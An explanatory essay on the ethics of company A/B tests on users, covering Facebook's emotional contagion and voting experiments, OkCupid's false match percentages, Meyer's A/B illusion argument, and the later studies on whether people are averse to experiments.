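# The ethics of company A/B tests and large online experiments on users

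## How companies experiment on users, and which research rules apply

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users version A of a product and others version B, then compares how the two groups behave. Search engines, social networks, shops and streaming services run these tests on anything from the colour of a link to the algorithm that chooses what people read, mostly without telling users. A university psychologist planning a similar experiment would normally have to submit the plan to an ethics committee and get the participants' consent. A public argument about whether companies owe their users similar protections began in 2014, after Facebook published an experiment that had changed how much emotional content almost 700,000 people saw from their friends.

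### How an A/B test works

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. According to Kohavi and Thomke's *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), managers gave the idea a low priority and left it alone for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that it would take little work to code and tested it.

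Bing's software randomly assigned users to one of two arms, the versions compared in an experiment. The control group, which gets no change, kept seeing the short headline, and the other users saw the long one. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such experiments, stress that each user should see the same version on every visit, and that knowing one user's arm should not help predict another's. The site logged clicks and advertising revenue, and analysts compared the two arms. Within hours, the long headline was earning so much that it set off an alert that usually means a bug. But the gain was real, and the long headline raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

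Random assignment makes it possible to attribute that 12% to the headline. With many thousands of users, chance divides the heavy searchers, the bargain hunters and the people who never click on advertisements about evenly between the two arms, and both arms run over the same days. The headline is then the only systematic difference between them. Some gap would appear by luck even if the headlines were identical, but such gaps tend to shrink as the number of users grows, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck would plausibly produce. They attribute anything well beyond that to the change in headline.

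If Bing had instead switched everybody to the long headline on a Monday and compared revenue with the week before, it could not have separated the headline's effect from those of other events that week, such as a holiday or a large advertiser's new campaign. Bing also makes dozens of other changes a month that affect revenue. Comparing users who happen to have different experiences can also mislead, because those users may differ in other ways. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users see more crashes and also tend to stay, not because crashes make people loyal.

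Companies test partly because they are bad at predicting which changes will help. Kohavi and Thomke report that 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results, and that at Microsoft as a whole, a third of ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did damage. InfoQ (2025) reported that about 12% of experiments at the music service Spotify produce a win, while 64% give the company usable information, often that a change would have made things worse.

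Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. Their paper, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, grew out of a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms. Companies count experiments differently, so their totals need careful comparison. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports more than 700,000 experiments for 2023, but in most of them, paid raters judged search results. The total included 16,871 live tests on ordinary users, which usually began with 0.1% of people.

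Some of the versions that companies test are not meant to improve the product. To measure how speed affects revenue, Bing delayed some users' searches and found that each 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook test that gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the quality signals that hold back clickbait. Those users were more active than the rest after a month but less active after two years. A test also shows only how a change affects the outcomes that the company measures. Worse search results make people search again and click on more advertisements, so a search engine that counted only queries and revenue would, for a while, record a worse product as a success.

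### Informed consent, review boards and the Common Rule

Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States, both are central requirements of the Common Rule, a regulation on research with human subjects that many federal agencies have adopted. HHS's *Lesson 1*, a training course from the US Department of Health and Human Services, traces the regulation to the Belmont Report of 1979 and its principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Consent falls under respect for persons. Research aims to produce general knowledge, not necessarily to benefit the people in it, so they should decide whether to take part.

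Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), investigators must tell people that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen and what the foreseeable risks are. They must also say that anyone may refuse or leave without penalty. A review board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Before approving a study, it must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained.

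These rules apply only to research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.102 Definitions* (2014) used the same words at the time of the Facebook dispute. Bing's test to decide which headline it should use is usually considered product development. KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, cited Google's 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that drew the most clicks on advertisements. It argued that Facebook would have faced no controversy had it studied users' emotions for purely internal purposes, and that the distinction between research and internal testing creates "weird disincentives". The definition depends on what a study is designed to do, and publication is only evidence of that, but in practice a company that keeps its findings to itself has less to explain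 than one that publishes them.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company test, even one that is plainly research. HHS acknowledges that no comprehensive set of regulations covers other studies. Some products have separate rules. For example, a company that tests a new drug with its own money may have to follow Food and Drug Administration rules. Many universities also choose to apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it. A professor could therefore need permission for an experiment that a company data scientist could run on the same people without it.

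The professor would not always need consent, though. In 2012, when Facebook ran its experiment, a board could waive it on four conditions, which CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a page from California State University San Marcos, sets out:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
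- the subjects get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia warns its researchers that the practicability condition is met only if they could not do the research without a waiver, and that difficulty in getting consent is not enough. A study might meet this condition if warning participants would spoil it. The 2018 revision added a further condition on identifiable data. Under both versions, the board decides whether to grant a waiver and must record its reasons.

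### The emotional contagion study

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends usually write more than anyone could read. Facebook constantly tests changes to the algorithm that makes the selection. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, published in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock presented their experiment as one of these tests, meant to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. They also used it for a scientific purpose, to test whether people catch emotions from what their friends write, without meeting or talking to them. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the study.

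The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software marked a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook then withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Omitted posts stayed on the friend's own page and could appear when the user loaded the feed again. The experiment did not affect private messages.

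Each half of the experiment needed its own control group because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%. Withholding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed 4.68% of a feed, and withholding a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.24%. Each control group lost the same share of posts as its treatment group, but chosen at random regardless of emotion, so the two groups differed only in the emotional content of their feeds.

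The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in people's own status updates during the week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once, and together they wrote over 122 million words.

| What Facebook held back | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
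| Negative posts | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

People who saw fewer positive posts therefore used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. The largest effects here are a tenth of that. (The 0.001 looks like a misprint, since the test statistic beside it corresponds to something nearer 0.01, still tiny.) The amount people wrote changed more. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook held back positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it held back negative ones.

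Kramer, Guillory and Hancock concluded that friends' emotions influence "our own moods". Their data support a narrower claim, because the experiment measured the words people used and didn't ask how they felt. They argued that people weren't merely copying their friends' vocabulary, since holding back negative posts also raised the use of positive words, but these crossover effects are the weaker ones in the paper's table. Under the paper's counting rule, a post complaining of "not a good day" counts as positive. The psychologist John Grohol, quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, also criticized the word counting and thought the researchers "put too much faith in the tools they're using". Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that small effects add up on a network as large as Facebook, and estimated that theirs would have amounted to hundreds of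 thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

### The reaction

The outcry over Facebook's study prompted the dating site OkCupid to publish a post about its own experiments. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics mainly objected that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that nobody outside had given the study a meaningful ethical review.

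The paper addressed consent in one sentence, which said that all users agree to Facebook's Data Use Policy before they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". That claim is hard to defend under the Common Rule. A general policy accepted at sign-up does not tell users the purpose, length or risks of a particular study. Anyone who declined the policy also could not have an account, which is the sort of penalty for refusal that the rule forbids.

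Other critics objected to the manipulation itself. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, a later paper on research ethics, states that the participants "were manipulated and caused harm". Manipulation is a fair word for a secret attempt to shift what people feel. The evidence of harm is much weaker, because the average effects were so small. Small averages can still hide a bad week for a few people, however. The only selection condition reported in the Facebook study was using the site in English, so the participants may have included teenagers or people with depression.

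Cornell's review board concluded that no review was necessary because Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research". The university said that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in initial discussions and in analysing the results but had not collected user data (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2014). VentureBeat's *Cornell University* noted that the ethicist Michelle Meyer agreed that federal policy did not require a review.

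The accounts of this decision are hard to reconcile. The researchers had told *PNAS* that the study fell outside Cornell's programme because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". But Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, recalled in comments quoted by Retraction Watch that they had reported Cornell's approval for work on a "pre-existing dataset". The published paper also credits all three authors with designing the research, which is a larger role than taking part in initial discussions. If the Cornell researchers did help to design the experiment, an IRB arguably had something to review before January 2012, but nobody consulted one until the experiment was over.

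In July 2014, *PNAS* published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. He wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule, and that the journal's policy is to follow the rule. But Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and the rule did not stop the authors from using data that Facebook already had. Verma stood by the decision to publish, and the journal did not retract the paper. He still called it "nevertheless a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

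## What Facebook and OkCupid did, and Meyer's defence of company testing

### Facebook's election experiment

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put every adult American user who opened the site into an experiment on voting. Most of them saw a box at the top of their News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to local polling places, a button reading "I Voted", a count of the users who had clicked it, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had done so. A second group saw the same box without the pictures, and a control group saw no box. Bond, Fariss and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2012 as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

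| What users saw | Number of users | Turnout compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Voting message with friends' faces | 60,055,176 | +0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17) |
| Voting message without faces | 611,044 | 0.00 points (standard error 0.28) |
| No message | 613,096 | – |

American states keep public records of who voted, but not how they voted. The researchers obtained the records of 13 states and matched 6.3 million Facebook users to them by name and date of birth, so the turnout figures come from about a tenth of the people in the experiment. A review board at the University of California, San Diego had approved a protocol that let them match users to voters one by one, but Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013) explain in *Yahtzee* that Facebook wanted more privacy. They therefore repeatedly sorted people into random groups and passed on only each group's total,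 which let them infer who had voted with an error rate of about 5%.

The standard error measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For the message with faces, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. The message probably raised turnout, but the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the headline figure of 0.39 points. The estimate of zero for the message without faces is even less precise, with an interval of roughly half a point on each side. Comparing the two messages directly gives better evidence that the faces mattered. The gap between them was also 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17.

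Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. They multiplied the effect, an increase of 0.39 points, by the number of users who had received the message and whom they could find in the voter records. They then divided by 0.40, because the 13 states held about 40% of the country's registered voters. For 2010, that is 0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40, or about 60,000. Applying the same increase to 60 million people would give about 234,000 votes. National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook* used 61 million and got 238,000.

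This method assumes that the message had no effect on anyone the researchers couldn't match. Some of those people weren't registered and couldn't have voted. Others were missing only because they used a nickname or had a typing error in their record, and the message may well have led some of them to vote. In that respect, 60,000 is a conservative estimate. It is also imprecise, since repeating the calculation with the ends of the 95% interval gives a range of about 9,000 to 110,000.

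Bond and colleagues attributed a further 280,000 votes to the friends of people who saw the faces. Because Facebook had assigned the messages at random, they could check whether people voted more often when a friend had received one. Messages to ordinary Facebook friends made no detectable difference. Each close friend who received the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, and the average user had about ten close friends. The researchers estimated what chance alone could produce by reshuffling the messages in simulations while keeping the friendships fixed, and 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174. The real figure is slightly above that range, and the researchers acknowledged that their cut-off for a close friend (the top fifth by frequency of interaction) was arbitrary.

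The team repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already pressing almost everyone to vote. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to the messages and 73.91% among those who weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Jones and colleagues adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimate became 0.24 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They calculated that the messages had produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The second experiment makes it more likely that the effect is real, although both intervals only just exclude zero.

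### Choosing whom to mobilize

In both elections Facebook picked the control group at random, so neither party's supporters were more likely to get a reminder. A company could instead remind only the people likely to vote for the candidate it preferred, using the kinds of information in Bond's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Essays in American Political Behavior*. Bond found that the effect of seeing friends' faces varied with age, education and number of friends, and also estimated the ideology of about 6.2 million users from the political pages they had liked.

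George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes. If a reminder raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, a platform would need to reach about 140,000 of one candidate's registered supporters to produce that many votes, before counting any effect on their friends. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a laboratory study of repeated reminders, reports a far larger effect, a 14.9% rise in voting intentions, and extrapolates to between 2 and 3 million extra voters in a national election. But people don't always do what they say they will, and the two experiments that checked voting records found much smaller effects.

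Even a reminder to vote sent to everyone isn't strictly neutral, because it helps whichever party has more supporters on the platform who would otherwise not vote. Facebook could have sent reminders to everyone, or only to selected users, without running an experiment. The experiment gave both the company and the public an estimate of how many votes such reminders could affect.

### OkCupid's three tests

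In July 2014, during the outcry over the emotional contagion study, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder announced that his site experimented on people too. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), he wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time, and he described three that OkCupid had run.

On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed every photo from the site for seven hours to promote a blind-date app. Use of the site fell sharply, but the people who stayed replied to more messages and had better conversations. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had begun without them, and many of those conversations stopped. OkCupid compared the seven hours with a normal Tuesday instead of running an A/B test, and the users who stayed may have been the ones who cared least about looks.

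For the second test, OkCupid took a small sample of profiles and hid the text half the time. Each profile got one set of ratings for the picture alone and another for the picture with the text. The two sets were so similar that Rudder estimated the text made up less than 10% of what people think of a profile.

The third test caused most of the controversy. OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage, and pairs with a high percentage tend to talk more. Rudder wondered whether this was only because the site had told them they would get on. So OkCupid displayed a 90% match to pairs whose real match was 30%. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid treats as the threshold for a real conversation. Staff then ran the test in reverse and told good matches that they were bad. Pairs did best when the match was good and OkCupid said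 so. If a pair could have only one of the two, Rudder wrote, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

Rudder gave no sample sizes, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of this was due to chance. Four messages are also weak evidence that two people like each other. One reader commented on Rudder's post that they had gone on plenty of dull dates with matches above 90%, and had kept going because they hoped the number was right.

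OkCupid told users the correct percentage after the test ended. In *It's Not OK Cupid*, a radio interview two days after the post (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder said that the notice went to every user who had sent a message after seeing a false percentage. If so, the users with the best reason to complain, those who never wrote to a good match because it was labelled as a bad one, may not have been told.

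Rudder argued that the test misled a small number of people for a while, whereas an untested algorithm might be misleading millions indefinitely. He agreed with the interviewer that OkCupid had run the test for its own good, not the public's. But he said that people trust a dating site to find them a partner, and that the site can keep that trust only by checking that its method works.

### Meyer's argument

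Michelle Meyer, the ethicist who had agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the Facebook study, turned this sort of defence into a general argument. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) argued that it is a mistake to judge a test of A against B to be worse than imposing either one, untested, on everyone. She called this mistaken intuition the A/B illusion.

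Her main example is a chief executive who suspects that some employees save too little for retirement. The company already sends everyone a letter about its savings plan, and she thinks that people would save more if the letter also told them what colleagues of their age put aside. She could send the new letter to everybody, and no one would expect her to ask permission. But if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the letter was the reason. She could find out by sending the new letter to a random half of the staff, as long as she didn't announce the comparison beforehand, because that would change how people behaved. In outline, Meyer reasons as follows:

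1. The company could acceptably give everyone A, and it could acceptably give everyone B.
2. Nobody has good evidence that one of them is worse for the people who will get it.
3. People don't consent when a company imposes A or B on all of them, so the lack of consent is no special mark against a test.
4. In a test each person gets either A or B, which the company could have given them anyway.

A test therefore wrongs nobody more than imposing A or B on everyone would. It also shows which works better, so testing is usually the better choice.

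Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, apply the same reasoning to Pearson, an education company. Pearson put encouraging messages into some versions of its teaching software and not into others, without telling the students, and critics attacked it for experimenting on them. Yet software with a few encouraging messages is unobjectionable, and so is software without them. Students don't normally get to choose between the two, and without a test Pearson could only have guessed whether the messages helped. (Meyer and her colleagues also ran surveys to find out how common this kind of objection is.)

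Meyer defends Facebook's emotional contagion study on the same grounds. In *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018), she points out that academics already disagreed about whether the News Feed harmed people. Some thought friends' happy posts made users feel worse about their own lives, and others thought friends' gloomy posts brought them down. Facebook was already choosing which posts everyone saw, so she thinks not finding out would have been harder to defend. This is a good reason to run some experiment, but a less convincing defence of the one Facebook ran, which counted the words in people's own posts. Someone who envies a friend's holiday may not write anything gloomier as a result.

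### The exceptions Meyer grants

Meyer's claim is narrower than the headline of the *New York Times* op-ed she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*. Her follow-up post, *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, lists the limits. The test must add little risk. It must examine how a product or policy affects the people who use it, not an unrelated scientific question, so that those who bear the risk can also benefit. Asking for consent must be certain to spoil the results, not merely be a nuisance.

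Some practices are wrong whether or not anyone tests them. Meyer's example is Facebook adjusting its News Feed to swing an election. An A/B test would show how well this worked, but Facebook should drop the scheme instead of testing it. This principle answers the worry about selective voting reminders, but only if outsiders find out about them. Other products are risky enough that companies should have to test them on small groups before release, as they do with new drugs.

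Meyer also expects a company to act on what it learns. If it keeps a practice that a test has shown to be harmful, it may at least owe its users the results. She favours outside review before an experiment and an explanation to its subjects afterwards. She and several co-authors had written in *Nature* that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have arranged both.

### Where the argument is weakest

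OkCupid's third test looks like plain lying, and another reader told Rudder so under his post. Meyer replies that OkCupid didn't know whether its algorithm could predict compatibility, so it gave nobody information it knew to be false. But OkCupid presented a number as its match percentage when it knew the algorithm had calculated a different one. The test also fails Meyer's first premise, because a dating site could not acceptably show false percentages to everyone. OkCupid could have run an honest test by hiding the percentage from a random group and checking whether good matches still talked more than bad ones. That would not have measured the power of suggestion, but it would have answered the question Rudder called the ultimate one, whether "this thing" even works. In OkCupid's favour, the lie was brief, the stakes for most people were low, and the company admitted it to at least some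 of those it had misled.

Another complaint is about companies' power over their users. When the op-ed appeared, Mary Gray remarked on Twitter that experiments are "not so awesome" for people who have been on the wrong end of them. Meyer answers that a company has just as much power over its users when it changes a product without a test, and that anyone who worries about vulnerable users should worry about both. She is right about that comparison, but a test can also add to a company's power, because the company learns from it how to influence people. After 2010, Facebook had an estimate of how showing people a row of their friends' faces affects voter turnout, which no rival or regulator could have produced without Facebook's help.

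The objection about secrecy is harder for Meyer to answer, because it identifies a real difference between a test and a general release. If a company gives everyone the same new version, users can compare notes, complain together or leave. In an A/B test, they may not know that anyone else is seeing something different. Meyer proposes telling users about testing in general terms. Because almost nobody reads ordinary terms of service, she suggests separate terms for research, perhaps with a short quiz to check that users understand them. She admits that this gives people little real choice if the company has no serious competitor.

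The op-ed reported that some managers refuse to tell employees about an experiment afterwards because they fear outrage. The law professor James Grimmelmann worried that readers would conclude companies may as well skip ethics review. Meyer rejected that conclusion and said people should get over the A/B illusion so that managers have less to fear from being open. She also warned that strict research rules could push companies to run the same tests without publishing the results.

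The most serious difficulty is that companies run tests for their own purposes. Ryan Calo, another law professor, objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer excludes such tests from her defence and gives an example of one. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of the money put into them instead of 5%. He placed otherwise identical machines of both kinds on the casino floor. Customers played them equally often and lost more on the 7% machines, so Caesars moved all its machines to 7%.

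If a 7% machine is acceptable, this test satisfies all four of Meyer's premises. It exposed gamblers only to what the casino could have imposed on everyone. But the knowledge it produced left later customers worse off. Meyer responds that discovering a profitable practice through an experiment doesn't make the practice wrong, and that whether casinos should keep 7% is a question for business ethics in general. That is a fair reply, but it means the argument shows only that a test of two acceptable options does no extra wrong to the people in it. Whether the test is good depends on what the company measures and what it does with the results, and users usually can't see either.

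Calo proposed consumer subject review boards for companies, and Meyer supports something similar, although she thinks university boards make too many mistakes to serve as a model. She most wants to copy their rule that some members must come from outside. Many of Facebook's critics in 2014 hadn't known that an algorithm chose the posts in their News Feed, and Meyer suggests that it may never have occurred to people inside the company that users didn't know. After the controversy, Facebook set up a standing group of five people, all Facebook employees, to review its more sensitive research.

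## Whether people object to experiments as such

Meyer treats the dislike of A/B tests as a mistake, but the outcry of 2014 was weak evidence that most people dislike them, because people who are angry about an experiment complain in public while those who don't mind it stay quiet. Psychologists and economists have since asked thousands of people what they think of experiments, and have disagreed sharply about what the answers mean.

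### The A/B effect

In 2019, Meyer and colleagues published 16 vignette studies, in which people judge a short invented scenario. The studies had 5,873 participants and used scenarios from nine domains. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

In the first scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters by reminding doctors of the standard safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would have the precautions printed on the back of doctors' ID badges, and rated this 3.93 on average. Others read that the director would put up a poster of the precautions in every room where doctors insert catheters, and rated this 4.35. The rest read that the director would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and rated this 2.74,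 below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers use the term "A/B effect" for cases where people rate an A/B test lower than the average rating of its two arms.

The effect was usually smaller outside hospitals. In a scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles, the two policies scored 4.20 and 3.98, and the test scored 3.51. About 28% of participants called the test inappropriate, compared with 12% and 19% for the policies. Scenarios about genetic testing, retirement plans, teachers' well-being, extreme poverty and the recruitment of health workers gave similar results. In a scenario about basic income, however, the policies scored 3.73 and 3.75 and the test scored 3.64, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

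Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Clinicians at Geisinger, the American health system where Meyer works, marked down the tests in two medical scenarios about as heavily as lay people had. Yet in an earlier survey of Geisinger staff, 98% had agreed that a health system needs to keep learning from its own practice.

Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers sorted the explanations from four of the experiments. Of the people who judged a test, 18% complained that patients had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy made this complaint, although neither set of scenarios mentioned consent. Another 24% of those judging a test objected to experimentation itself, with remarks about "guinea pigs" or "playing with lives". Only one person made that objection to a policy. Nearly a tenth of all participants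 thought the experts already knew what worked, or ought to know.

Some people may think it unfair to let chance decide who gets which treatment. To test whether this explains objections to experiments, Meyer and her colleagues wrote a scenario about a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe one approved blood pressure drug, others prescribe another, and patients see whichever doctor is free. Chance therefore decides which drug a patient gets even without an experiment. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, still rated the experiment clearly lower (d = 0.64). Among participants recruited through another service, Pollfish, the difference was much smaller (d = 0.15) and might have been due to chance.

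### Averages and worst arms

Three researchers, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, objected that an A/B effect can appear even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose two people rate the same two policies and a test of one against the other:

| | Policy A | Policy B | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

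Each of the two people dislikes a different policy, and dislikes the test just as much because it would impose that policy on somebody. The test therefore averages 2, while each policy averages 3.5. Experiment aversion in the strict sense means rating an experiment below the policy one likes least, and neither person does that. Meyer's team couldn't tell whether their participants were averse in this sense, because each had rated only one option.

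Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, tried to estimate how people would rate the policy they liked less in seven of the nine scenarios. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario and found a modest correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings. They then paired ratings from the 2019 data to match that correlation, treated each pair as one person and kept the lower rating. These lower ratings averaged 3.44 and the experiments averaged 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer's team disputed that this corrected an error and called it an "additional empirical exercise". The estimate depends on a correlation taken from a different sample, although other plausible correlations barely changed the result. It also averages over seven scenarios, which could hide aversion in some of them.

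The two scenarios left out, the hospital checklist and the blood pressure drugs, had shown the largest A/B effect. Participants were still averse to these experiments under the same calculation, which Dietvorst and colleagues attributed to the way Meyer's team had written the scenarios. In the checklist scenario, readers learn only in the experiment version that the director has both badges and posters available and is withholding one from each patient for no stated reason. In the drug scenario, the doctor seems unsure how to treat patients only in the experiment version, and might even be running an illegal trial. Participants may have objected to these details rather than to the experiment.

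*Critical condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six earlier studies by the same three researchers, which are closer to the Facebook and OkCupid cases because they concern companies. Participants judged either a change of company policy or an experiment that tested it. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the policy.

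Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview with Simonsohn, gives the example of a company paying employees €5 to go to the gym. People don't mind the payment, so they don't mind a test in which only some employees are offered it. They do mind a company fining employees who stay at home, so they also object to a test of the fine. Simonsohn thinks Facebook's critics were likewise upset by what it did to the News Feed, and would have been angrier if it had done this to everyone. OkCupid's false match percentages fit this account well.

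Simonsohn and Meyer both think it is ethical to test one acceptable option against another, but they disagree about whether the public sees it that way. If Simonsohn is right, a company can be open about its tests and avoid most of the anger by leaving out versions that people would reject even without a test. If Meyer is right, even harmless tests will attract complaints, which gives managers a reason to keep quiet about them.

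### Asking the same people about all three options

Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) addressed the statistical objection directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. They showed 1,955 people both policies and the experiment on one page and asked them to rate all three, then rank them. This let them compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the policy they liked less.

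| Scenario | Average rating of worst arm | Average rating of A/B test | Ranked test best | Ranked test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the average rating of the test was below that of the worst arm, which met the strict criterion. The exception was autonomous vehicles, where people preferred the test to their less favoured policy. The scenarios on genetic testing and retirement plans are especially good evidence for Meyer's side because they are among the seven where Dietvorst and colleagues had found no aversion overall. The new design also weakens the complaint about the hospital director, since all participants could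 see that both badges and posters were available. It doesn't address the complaint that the doctor seems unsure only when running an experiment.

Participants disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. Across the five scenarios, 44% of participants ranked the test worst and 37% ranked it best. In the drug scenario, a clear majority thought the test was the best option, but those who disliked it rated it so low that its average fell below that of the lower-rated policy. Overall, 37% rated the test below both policies, and 24% called it inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate.

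Those last two percentages need some caution. Heck and colleagues checked whether they were above zero, but people who answered carelessly could easily rate the experiment below both policies by accident. Careless answers have the opposite effect on the comparison of averages, where they make aversion harder to detect. The lower of two policy ratings tends to be one that came out too low by chance, so the worse policy looks worse than it is. The averages are therefore stronger evidence that some people dislike the experiment more than either policy, though they don't show that most people do.

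### Does the finding generalize?

The next challenge was *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023), which reports seven further studies with 5,200 participants. Nina Mažar of Boston University and two researchers at Aarhus University repeated one of the original studies exactly and made changes in the other six. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they recruited people in several Western countries and on other platforms, altered some of the wording, including the tense, and offered more ways to respond. The exact repetition reproduced the original result, but the other six studies did not show a general aversion to experiments. Mažar concluded that policymakers may not need to worry more about experiments than about policies imposed on everybody.

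In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the team had changed too many things at once. Participants now judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision and answered six questions about each, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Some of the six questions did reveal aversion. Bas and colleagues also suggested that the long descriptions may have bored people into giving uninformative answers.

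This is a good reason not to treat the six studies as proof that the aversion is absent. But if people disliked experiments as such, their dislike would probably persist after a change of tense or a few extra questions. Vogt and colleagues continued the argument in a 2024 letter, and Mažar's team responded in *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), whose subtitle is a question about what it means for a phenomenon to generalize. A result can be repeatable with one description of a hospital and still be a poor guide to how a company's users would react to its next test.

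### What people choose

People can think an experiment is not the most moral option and still want it to be run. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) compared people's moral judgements with their choices, using a German programme that helps low-income households replace inefficient fridges and freezers. The programme could send households a letter stressing what they would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the appliance, or run an experiment that assigned households to the letter or the reminder at random.

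In an initial survey of 600 Germans, the researchers asked one group which of the three options was morally most appropriate, and 39% chose the experiment. They asked a second group what a policymaker should do, and 69% chose the experiment. They asked a third group what they would do themselves, and a little over 60% chose it. Across this scenario and five from earlier studies, average support was 28% on the moral question and at least 42% on each of the other two.

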